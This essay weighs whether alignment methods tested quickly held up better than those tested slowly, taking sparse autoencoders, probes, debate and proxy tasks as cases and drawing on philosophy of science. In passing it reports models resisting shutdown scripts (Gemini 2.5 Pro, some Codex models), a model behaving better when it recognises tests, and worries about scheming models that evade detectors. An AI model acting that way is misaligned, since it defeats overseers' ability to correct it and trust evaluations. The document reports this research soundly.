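# Whether quickly tested alignment ideas held up better than slowly tested ones

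## What counts as a quick test and what counts as holding up

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Its methods include ways to train a model and ways to read what goes on inside it. Some methods went through a demanding experiment within months of being proposed, while others went years without one. People disagree about whether the quickly tested methods turned out more reliable, and whether fast judgements led researchers to drop ideas that deserved more time.

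The dispute matters in practice because research groups rarely wait for complete evidence before they fund, adopt or drop a line of work. An early progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what neural networks compute internally, listed two main goals, both concerning a single method, the sparse autoencoder. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported that the method had performed worse than a much simpler one on a practical task and that the team was moving its effort elsewhere. They also guessed that the whole field had put too much effort into the method. An earlier test would have saved a good deal of work if they were right, but other groups may have followed the team in abandoning a useful line of research if they were wrong.

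### The basic concepts

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed a layer of 512 artificial neurons in a very small language model, where every piece of text produces 512 activations. These are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

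A linear probe is a classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold (w·x + b > 0, where x is the list of activations). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. In one task, the model is given an athlete's name, and the probe uses only the activations to classify whether the athlete plays basketball. The correct output is "yes" for Jimmy Butler and "no" for Steve Balboni. Safety researchers would like to use probes to detect properties such as harmful intent.

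A baseline is a simpler method that a new method must beat on the same task to be worth using. A weak baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is, as Kantamneni and Engels found when they tested sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to represent activations using a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature is a readable concept. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that letting SAE-based probes use a whole text instead of only its last token (a word or piece of a word) raised the share of comparisons those probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes were still reading only the last token. When the researchers gave them the whole text too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

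Researchers often cannot run the test that matters, because it concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. They then use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal on future ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. If the real goal is to stop future models from behaving better whenever they detect a test, the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model had shown 0% misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted from its activations a direction linked to recognising tests. A proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to open admissions of lying would score very well on a benchmark full of them, but would miss a model that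 deceives without announcing it.

Testing out of distribution means testing on data that differ systematically from the training data. Smith and colleagues wanted probes that detect harmful requests even inside a jailbreak, a wording designed to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They trained the probes with four jailbreaks and tested them with two others that were not used in training. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe on historical figures and tested it on cartoon characters. For safety purposes, the out-of-distribution result is usually the one to look at first, because a monitor is of little use if it works only on attacks its builders already know about.

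### Four dates in the life of an idea

The proposal is the first clear statement of an idea. The first test is the earliest experiment on it, usually run by the proposers. An independent test is a later experiment by other people, with strong baselines or with conditions chosen to expose failure. The verdict is a public judgement, by a team or the field, on whether the idea is worth further work.

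The lag is the time from an idea's proposal to its first serious test. People can reasonably disagree about both dates, so a lag means little unless we say which test we counted.

SAEs show how much the starting point matters. Most accounts of the recent enthusiasm begin in October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published their study, but they wrote that the underlying decomposition "is not new". It comes from sparse coding, which describes each item of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to natural images to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) used it to separate the meanings of words such as "tie" and "spring" in word embeddings, the lists of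 numbers by which language software represents words. Subramanian and colleagues passed word embeddings through a sparse autoencoder in 2018, according to *Word Equations* (2020). *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied sparse coding to the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran the first test aimed at the problem as alignment researchers now see it, and described it in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers generated artificial activations from features they had chosen and checked whether an SAE could recover those features. They were slightly surprised that it could. The results on a small real language model looked different enough that they called for more experiments. Other people soon repeated the part with artificial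 data, and *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* lists further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. These replications are good evidence that the original calculation was sound, but they don't count as independent tests in the sense above because they kept the easy conditions under which the method had already worked.

Many experiments also followed the 2023 study, but most were no closer to a serious test. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could rebuild the activations from a small number of features. The team later wrote that in the first six months it had not learned much about whether SAEs could do what it wanted. The number of papers on an idea is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone has tested it.

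The study by Kantamneni and colleagues qualifies because it had outside authors, strong baselines and deliberately difficult conditions. "Independent" here means only independent of the proposers. Two of the study's authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote DeepMind's negative assessment that year, so the two results are not entirely separate evidence. However, the lead authors say they had wanted SAEs to succeed, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain their findings.

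Debate has a clear proposal date, but the date of its first test depends on what counts as a test. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper also reports an experiment in which two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from random pixels and 88.9% through debate. This is a real result, but the experiment involved no language or human judge, and the debaters chose their pixels by a search procedure, without training. Irving and colleagues left most of their planned experiments to future work, partly because the dialogue systems of 2018 were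 too weak. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested free-text debates with human judges. Serious tests with language models as the debaters came only around 2024, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

| Idea | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Independent test by Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | 29 years |
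| SAEs | Conjecture, 2022 | The same test | Two to three years |
| SAEs | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | The same test | Under two years |
| Debate | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | First test, in the proposal itself | None |
| Debate | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Serious tests with language models as debaters | About six years |

Someone could make quick testing look good or bad largely by choosing which rows of this table to use. The fairest starting point is when somebody states the method together with the purpose it is later judged on. For SAEs that is 2022, since Olshausen and Field were studying vision rather than language model safety. Earlier work on transformers could justify 2021 instead, but that would change the lag by only a year, which matters far less than the choice between 1996 and 2023. The independent test is the better default end point, because proposers naturally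 begin with conditions under which their idea might work.

### Holding up, and for what purpose

An idea held up if it survived independent tests for its stated purpose and people still use or build on it for that purpose. Continued use alone is too weak a standard, because a flawed method can stay popular for years. The introduction to *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) still describes SAEs as a widely used way to analyse models, and also notes that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features.

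The words "for its stated purpose" matter most, because one method can fail at one job and succeed at another. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sort the published results on SAEs by whether the researcher can name the concept in advance. Simple baselines beat SAEs when the concept is known ("Does this text mention dogs?"). SAEs have succeeded when it is unknown, for example when a researcher wants to find out which concepts predict that readers will engage with a news headline. An ordinary probe can't do this, because someone has to name the concept before training it. Smith and colleagues found a small example in their own negative study, where the SAE features quickly revealed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts that a probe might otherwise have learned to rely on.

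So SAEs could fail as detectors and still be useful for exploration. A commenter on the *Takeaways* post doubted that even a perfect SAE, one that recovered every feature in the model without error, would do well in a probing contest. If that is right, losing such a contest is weak evidence about the use that SAEs' proposers cared about most.

This can be abused by giving a method a new purpose whenever it fails at the old one, so that no method ever fails. A new purpose, including exploration, should therefore count as a new claim that needs its own test against its own baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find faults in datasets. The early results looked promising, but the team then got similar results with simpler methods, though they said these took more effort. Google DeepMind's team had originally hoped that SAEs would give a readable account of any activation.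 The claim that SAEs are useful for finding things one wasn't looking for is much smaller, and it can be true even if the original hope has failed.

### Which cases count

Only methods count as cases, not predictions about how AI systems will behave, even important predictions that turn out to be true. For example, somebody might have predicted that models would learn to recognise tests and behave better during them, and the episode with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would support that prediction. But a prediction has no baseline to beat and nobody can deploy it, so its success doesn't show whether early experiments are a good guide to which methods work. The technique that researchers used to suppress the behaviour is a method, so it could be a case.

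Each case also needs a proposal that can be dated, and either an independent test that can be dated or documentation that there was none. This excludes ideas whose history depends on someone's memory of who said what first. It also excludes ideas that a team tried for two weeks, saw fail and never published, so the record of quickly tested ideas is missing many of its failures and probably looks better than it should. Ideas that nobody found interesting enough to test are missing too. The remaining cases are mostly well known, and there are too few for percentages to mean much.

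The question of whether quickly tested ideas survive more often is easy to confuse with whether quick verdicts are correct more often. Researchers could test ten ideas within a year and judge all ten correctly, yet keep only two. A more timid group that tests only safe variations on what already works may keep nine of its ten ideas, and the one it rejects may be the only one that would have mattered.

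Whether an idea survived is easier to observe than whether the verdict on it was correct, because judging the verdict requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. A false positive, a test result that supports an idea that doesn't work, tends to surface eventually because people keep using the method and run into its failures. But a false negative, a result that rejects an idea that would have worked, can stay hidden for good, since few people retest something the field has dropped. Smith and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty in their own verdict on SAEs, writing that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

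## The case that quick tests give the most reliable knowledge

The Google DeepMind team that moved away from SAEs in 2025 also made the fullest case for quick testing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, explains why they no longer aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Their priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. They now choose problems that seem to matter for that and judge their progress by results on concrete tasks. They argue that more researchers should work this way, but not the whole field, and they call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

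### Why a task is better than an impression

The argument starts from the team's remark that "it is easy to fool ourselves when doing research". People who study the inside of neural networks can fool themselves in many ways. For example, they often score a feature by how well a short description predicts when it becomes active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such scores can be high even for random structure. They also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than bad experiments, but readers who take the words at face value are still misled.

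DeepMind's remedy is the proxy task. The researchers first name their real goal, which they call a North Star, and then choose a proxy for it. The proxy is good enough if solving it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. One North Star is identifying hidden goals in future AI systems, and one proxy for it was to train a model to pursue a secret goal and have researchers who didn't know the goal try to find it. The DeepMind team admires this experiment but faults it for giving the searchers a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so that some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

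A proxy task can be as small as one prediction. Suppose a researcher thinks that an SAE feature represents a model's awareness of being tested. Finding that the texts that activate the feature look right is weak evidence, because the researcher is the one interpreting them. The evidence is stronger if the researcher builds a vector from prompts about tests, adds it to the model's activations and sees the model's behaviour change as predicted.

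The team says that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark". It believes that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and that research with regular feedback advances faster for the same effort. It would believe this even if AGI were twenty years away, although it puts extra value on work that could produce results within two to five years.

This step has the least support. The team doesn't compare projects that had feedback with projects that lacked it, and faster progress is not the same as more reliable conclusions. The two are connected, because a group that tests its beliefs every two weeks can discover a mistake before building six months of work on it, but only if the test can expose the mistake.

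### What the team learned from its SAE work

The team's main evidence is its own history with SAEs. For months it scored them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations. In that time it found designs with lower error and learned that nothing broke when researchers applied SAEs to the largest models. But nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so a better score didn't show whether the original hope was realistic. Nanda described the first half of 2024 similarly in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out. His team had a score it could improve, but he doubted whether improving it helped.

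The team learned far more once it tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on specific tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model, though they did better at exploration. The team doubts it could have reached its decision on SAEs with any confidence without these tasks.

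That seems right. Some of the early work probably had to come first, because nobody can test an SAE on a large model before training one for it. But training a probe on SAE features takes fairly little work, and the team could presumably have done it months earlier. The episode is therefore good evidence that the team spent too long on an uninformative measurement, but whether its eventual verdict was correct depends on how good the later experiments were.

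### The working rules

The team distinguishes focused projects, which begin with a proxy task, from exploratory ones, which begin with curiosity. For exploratory work it sets a time limit in advance, usually an ambitious two weeks. During that time the researchers can follow whatever interests them, though they should stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end they look for an objective task that their findings help with. They may choose the task to suit the findings, but if they can't find one after a real effort, they should usually move on. The team allows one time-limited extension and advises against a second.

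Two researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the guess had been wrong, this experiment would probably have shown it.

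The two-week limit is flexible. The team says that readers can treat it as an instruction to "check in after two weeks" and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. If one approach fails, they can try another on the same problem, and research on new network architectures needs longer periods. So the limit is mainly for deciding what a researcher does next, and reaching it without success isn't grounds for publicly declaring an idea dead.

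Another of the team's rules is to spend a few days on simple methods before building anything complicated. These methods include changing the prompt, training a linear probe, steering (adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one) and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The team followed this rule when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

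The result was quick and easy to get, but it applied only to that model. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could not investigate why, because those models are closed to outsiders. They could only guess that models specialised for coding tend to treat a shutdown script as a puzzle.

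DeepMind's post opens with the successful steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did that work, doesn't fully follow the post's rules. The team prefers to explore freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. Another project under Lindsey went on for a month or two without a clear goal before its researchers found anything they could turn into a task. DeepMind's team thinks that Lindsey's group can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new model.

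Academic researchers Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, arguing that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible outside their field. They want researchers who propose an action to carry it out, test it in realistic conditions and show that it beats standard baselines such as prompting. They note that most of machine learning has benchmarks that quickly show whether a new method is better, while interpretability papers can be accepted for novelty alone. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. But Orgad and colleagues ask for strong tests more than early ones, and they explicitly leave room for exploratory work that has no application yet.

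### Which test to run first

DeepMind's team names Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, among the outsiders who had argued for a similar approach. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) treats a project as a series of uncertain steps that must all succeed, and recommends starting with the step that gives the most information per unit of time. Like many people, he used to start with the easy steps, then reach the hard part, find a fundamental obstacle and throw most of the earlier work away. Starting with the hardest step is not always right either, because it may take so long that a quicker step would have revealed a fatal problem sooner.

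He offers two ways to calculate this. The first assumes that a failure appears only at the end of a step. With two steps, the time a researcher can expect to save by doing one of them first is that step's chance of failure multiplied by the other step's length. The second method assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment during a step. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate λ satisfies e^(−λT) = p, so λ = ln(1/p) / T. The researcher then starts with the step that has the highest rate.

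| Pair | Step | Chance of success | Length | Expected saving if done first | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, familiar calculation | 90% | 12 hours | 12 minutes | 0.009 |
| 1 | Short, unfamiliar step | 65% | 2 hours | 4 hours 12 minutes | 0.215 |
| 2 | Easy step | 90% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.211 |
| 2 | Hard step | 40% | 4 hours | 18 minutes | 0.229 |

In the first pair, both calculations strongly favour starting with the short, unfamiliar step. If it fails, which happens 35% of the time, the researcher avoids twelve hours of work. In the second pair, the calculations favour different orders, but only slightly, so the order hardly matters. Steinhardt admits that the numbers are invented and that nobody can estimate real probabilities so precisely. Still, a short experiment with a serious chance of failing should usually come early, so the probe test on SAEs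 should probably have come before much of the work on reducing their error.

Researchers can often do even better by looking for a quick way to check whether a step is feasible before they carry it out. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and inspect them before spending days on the rest. Steinhardt also recommends simple baselines and ceilings, which show how well a system could perform if one difficult component worked perfectly. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and that afterward he completed a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he acknowledges that other changes helped too.

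Steinhardt is much more cautious about what a failed experiment proves. A general approach with just three connected steps, and ten ways to do each, has a thousand possible versions, so a researcher who tries one and fails has ruled out only 0.1% of the approach. He therefore asks why each attempt failed and whether the same cause would defeat the other versions, and he sees little value in publishing a negative result that doesn't explain the failure. On his view, a quick test can show that one version fails, but rejecting the whole approach requires a reason that covers the versions nobody tried.

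### The appeal to the history of science

Some supporters of testing argue from history that fields that can't obtain new evidence tend to split into schools that argue for generations without settling anything. One reason is that errors accumulate. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only about 35%, and without observations nobody can tell which step went wrong. Another reason is that people overlook even simple arguments. Anyone could have noticed long before Darwin that offspring inherit traits and that some organisms leave more offspring than others, yet nobody worked out the theory of evolution in full until the nineteenth century.

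Practical work has also often come before theory. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and engineers improved the design for a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain the limits on its efficiency. On this view, alignment researchers should deliberately produce and study problems such as deception in today's weaker models, since experiments on a dangerously capable system might come too late.

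The history supports testing ideas regularly against evidence more clearly than it supports testing them quickly. The steam engine improved slowly, through many decades of trial and error. General relativity was formulated long before most of the evidence for it was found.

### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

The main objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people try hard to improve it. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that it applies to their own approach. They write that people who optimise too hard for a proxy will tailor their work to its peculiarities and leave the underlying problem unsolved.

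One of their own examples shows how easily this could happen. Researchers studying why models invent facts found SAE features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a given person or thing. Manipulating these features could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance about a simple question. There are many ways to disrupt a model's willingness to say "I don't know", so a direct search for that effect could succeed without teaching the researchers much. The DeepMind team found the result convincing because the search that turned up the features did not consider whether the model declined to answer.

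The team recommends red-teaming the proxy, which means deliberately looking for ways it could mislead. Researchers should regularly ask how the proxy could diverge from the real goal, what they would miss by tracking only the proxy, and what happens on different data. If the proxy no longer tracks the goal, they should change it or pick another.

Critics in 2026 found this insufficient. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how a team would notice that its proxy had stopped working. The people checking the proxy also chose it and have been doing well on it. If they fool themselves as easily as the argument assumes, they may also fool themselves about whether the proxy still works. An independent test would help more, because outsiders have less reason to defend the original choice.

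Joshi and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. For example, a probe might detect harmful requests in a dataset where all the harmful requests happen to be short. The probe may have learned harmfulness or length, and no score on that dataset can distinguish the two. Researchers need data in which harmfulness and length vary separately. Joshi and colleagues interpret the poor performance of SAE probes on unfamiliar data in this way, and conclude that researchers should improve how they constrain and evaluate SAEs rather than discard them. Their standard is demanding, because researchers have to think of a rival explanation before they can collect data to exclude it. But it gives researchers something specific to look for, unlike general advice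 to be suspicious.

Proxy tasks may also crowd out work that they measure badly. A study may reveal something true about how a model works without beating a simple baseline at anything. If a team continues only the projects that improve a score, it will gradually stop producing such studies, even if it says it values understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations and treats none of them as best for every purpose.

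The hardest cases involve future models that differ from today's. DeepMind's team found that prefilling, in which a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer and lets it continue, was among the best ways to extract a model's secrets. A commenter on the team's post expected this to stop working as models become better at recognising it. If so, a fair comparison on current models could favour a method that fails on future ones. The commenter suggested teaching a current model about prefilling and running the comparison again. One of the post's authors agreed that models artificially altered in this way can test a narrow prediction, but preferred real models wherever they are a good proxy.

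Sometimes neither is available. Future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and the team considers it extremely important to be able to detect deception in them. But it doesn't know what such models will look like, so it thinks researchers can't yet study the problem productively. When the available proxies are this poor, the team usually advises waiting.

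## The case that quick verdicts discard good ideas

Nobody knows how closely future AI systems will resemble today's. Google DeepMind's team responds by working on problems it can already measure. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the same uncertainty is a reason to pursue a more ambitious goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defends trying to understand completely how neural networks work, a goal that DeepMind's team gave up that same month.

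### Knowing why a method works

Gao thinks safety researchers who get a model to behave well without knowing why their method works are like people who fix broken software by changing settings until it works again. Those people don't know which change helped, so they can't predict when the fault will come back. Researchers who know why their method works can tell which changes to the model would break the method, and they are more likely to get a warning before it fails.

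A score on a proxy task doesn't show whether a method will keep working when models change. A linear probe could beat a more ambitious method on every current dataset and still be the first to fail on later models. A verdict based on those results would then be wrong even though the results were accurate.

Understanding matters even more when a model that shares its makers' aims and one that only pretends to (researchers call this scheming) can behave identically in every test. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which often misleads. A programmer who switches to a debugger may discover many false assumptions at once.

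There is little evidence for this argument so far. DeepMind's failed prediction about SAE probes on unfamiliar data is evidence against a limited version of it. Gao could answer that SAEs give only partial understanding, but in that case nobody has tested the full claim, because nobody fully understands a large model.

### When every method scores zero

Gao wants feedback as much as the pragmatists do, and he writes that a field needs it to stay healthy, but he disagrees with them about which measurements to rely on. For a single feature, he would have researchers write an explanation of when it activates, predict its activations from that explanation alone, and replace the real values with the predictions. If the model still performs as well, the explanation has captured what matters. For a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour, he recommends causal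 scrubbing, in which researchers replace the activations that their explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour remains.

Gao reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker measures. A zero for every method is a poor reason to drop any of them, since it doesn't show which is closest to working. But a hopeless method would also score zero, so Gao still needs other evidence that the field is on the right path.

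Gao points to how much simpler the circuits have become. In 2022, researchers explained how a model picks the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation left out another major part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. However, his team trained new models designed to be easy to read, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder, though he guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models.

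Gao also says that few researchers want to write a paper using a stricter measure, because they may work harder and still get a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Expecting visible gains every few weeks would probably make this worse. His solution is for the field to value rigour more, but that would be hard to bring about.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that fully understanding a model makes sense as a goal. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, there is too much detail for anyone to manage. If it only requires good approximate explanations, those are still hard to get in practice, partly because other components can take over when researchers disable one. The commenter also wondered how this more modest goal would differ from pragmatic interpretability, but still wanted the ambitious work to continue alongside other approaches because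 it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

Another commenter disagreed with the pragmatists about what makes research promising, and said the word should mean that a line of work "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it seems very limited now. The commenter also argued that simple detectors can only work so well, because once developers use a detector's output to change a model, the model has an incentive to hide what the detector reads. Early comparisons usually happen before developers have used a detector this way, so they could favour one that would later stop working.

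The ten-year standard makes it harder to dismiss ideas too early, but also harder to dismiss them at all, because almost any research might lead somewhere in ten years. The standard is useful only if researchers can say what they expect to see after a year or two, and Gao's series of increasingly strict measures is a reasonable attempt to set those expectations.

### Discoveries nobody could have justified in advance

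In its post, DeepMind asks researchers to think about how their work will help AGI go well. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important scientific work, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out the theory. They would have done worse still if they had considered only plans they expected to succeed within ten years. Ngo later clarified that he meant his harsher criticisms mainly for other parts of the field.

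Ngo's examples work better against demands for a payoff than against early tests. Newton couldn't have listed the uses of his mechanics, but he could compare its predictions with the motions of the planets. So a researcher who can't name an application for an idea may still be able to name an observation that would show it is wrong. Ngo's argument is therefore a reason to separate the demand for a payoff from the demand for a test. DeepMind's proxy tasks combine them, because a good proxy must be measurable and must also track a goal that matters.

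The examples are also a biased sample. People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally curious researchers who found nothing. Another commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Neither offered figures, so the exchange doesn't settle how much curiosity-driven work a field should support.

### Lakatos on early refutation

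The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a more general reason to distrust early refutations. He disagreed with the view that scientists should drop a theory once a well-tested observation contradicts it, which he considered a naive strand of Karl Popper's philosophy. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that refuting a theory differs from rejecting it.

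He imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravity using satellites that orbit a distant star. The satellites' measured positions contradict the theory. But the astronomers can observe the satellites only by radio, so they rely on a theory of radio optics to turn signals into positions, and the mistake could be in that theory instead. In general, a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together predict an observation O. If O doesn't occur, T and A can't both be true, but logic alone doesn't show which is false.

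A test of SAEs depends on many auxiliary assumptions, such as that the SAE was trained well, that it was large enough, that the dataset's labels are correct, and that a probe is a fair way to use the features. If the SAE underperforms, any of these assumptions could be at fault, which is why Smith and colleagues found it so hard to separate fundamental problems from fixable ones. But this explanation becomes weaker each time someone changes an assumption and gets the same result. If SAEs of several sizes and designs underperform on many datasets, the most likely explanation is that the idea itself is flawed.

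Sometimes the excuse for a failed test turns out to be right. Lakatos mentions the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine seemed to refute him, because chemists measured its weight at about 35.5. A century later they learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. The measurement was accurate, but chemists had wrongly assumed they were weighing one kind of atom.

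Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme has a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of assumptions that researchers may revise when a prediction fails. Every programme has unsolved problems at every stage, so in his words all theories are "born refuted". A programme is progressive if its revisions lead to surprising new predictions and some of them come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures. No single early test can settle a young programme's worth, because there has been little chance to see which kind it is.

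By this standard, the failed prediction about SAE probes and unfamiliar data counts against SAEs but isn't enough reason to abandon them. A series of such failures, each with its own explanation afterwards, would be much stronger evidence against them.

The standard objection to Lakatos is that he never says when to abandon a research programme. His friend Paul Feyerabend argued that if scientists and funders must abandon degenerating programmes, they will sometimes abandon one that was about to recover, but if they are free to continue, the method forbids nothing. Lakatos replied that his method appraises programmes and doesn't advise anyone what to do, and that scientists may keep working on a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos's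 method gives little help to a research manager who has to assign people to projects.

Lakatos's own side also made a premature judgement. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of massive differences between the scores of successive generations. Heredity couldn't explain them, because the younger groups were the children and grandchildren of the older ones, and the environmental programme became the leading one.

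### Communities that agree too soon

A field doesn't need all its members to make the same choice. When most researchers leave a disappointing method but a few continue, the others can return if those few succeed. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study when this happens and found a trade-off between how reliable a community is and how quickly it learns.

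His model is easiest to picture as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that the old drug cures exactly half of all patients. The new drug cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor begins with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if her belief is above 0.5. In each round she treats 1,000 patients with the drug she prefers, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the doctors she communicates with. Only patients who receive the new drug provide information, so if every doctor returns to the old one, they stop learning and never correct the mistake.

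Under Bayes's rule, if the new drug cures k patients out of n, a doctor multiplies her odds that it is better by (0.501/0.499)^(2k−n). If it cures only 490 out of 1,000, the exponent is −20 and the odds fall by about 8%. A doctor whose belief was 0.51 ends up at about 0.49 and switches back to the old drug, although the new one is better. A drug with a true cure rate of 50.1% will cure 490 patients or fewer in about a quarter of batches of 1,000.

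If all the doctors share their results, every one of them sees each unlucky batch, and a few such batches can turn the whole group against the new drug even though it is better. If they are arranged in a ring and each shares results with only two neighbours, fewer doctors see each unlucky batch. Some keep prescribing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. In Zollman's simulations, groups that shared everything agreed sooner but settled on the worse drug more often.

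In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. Researchers with strong initial beliefs don't abandon a method after a few bad results, even if they hear about all of them. But if researchers are both stubborn and poorly informed, they may never agree. The group needs enough disagreement to explore both methods, but it must eventually agree.

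Similarly, when a prominent alignment team announces that it is leaving a method, other teams may stop producing the evidence that could show the decision was a mistake. However, the model assumes that the methods being compared are almost equally good.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how much this assumption matters by repeating the simulations with many combinations of group size, batch size and success rate, running each at least 10,000 times. Sharing less improved accuracy only when learning was especially difficult, with few researchers, small batches of data and two methods with nearly equal success rates. In a group of ten with batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was less than 2% when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

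Larger groups also gained little from sharing less, and they were much slower. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

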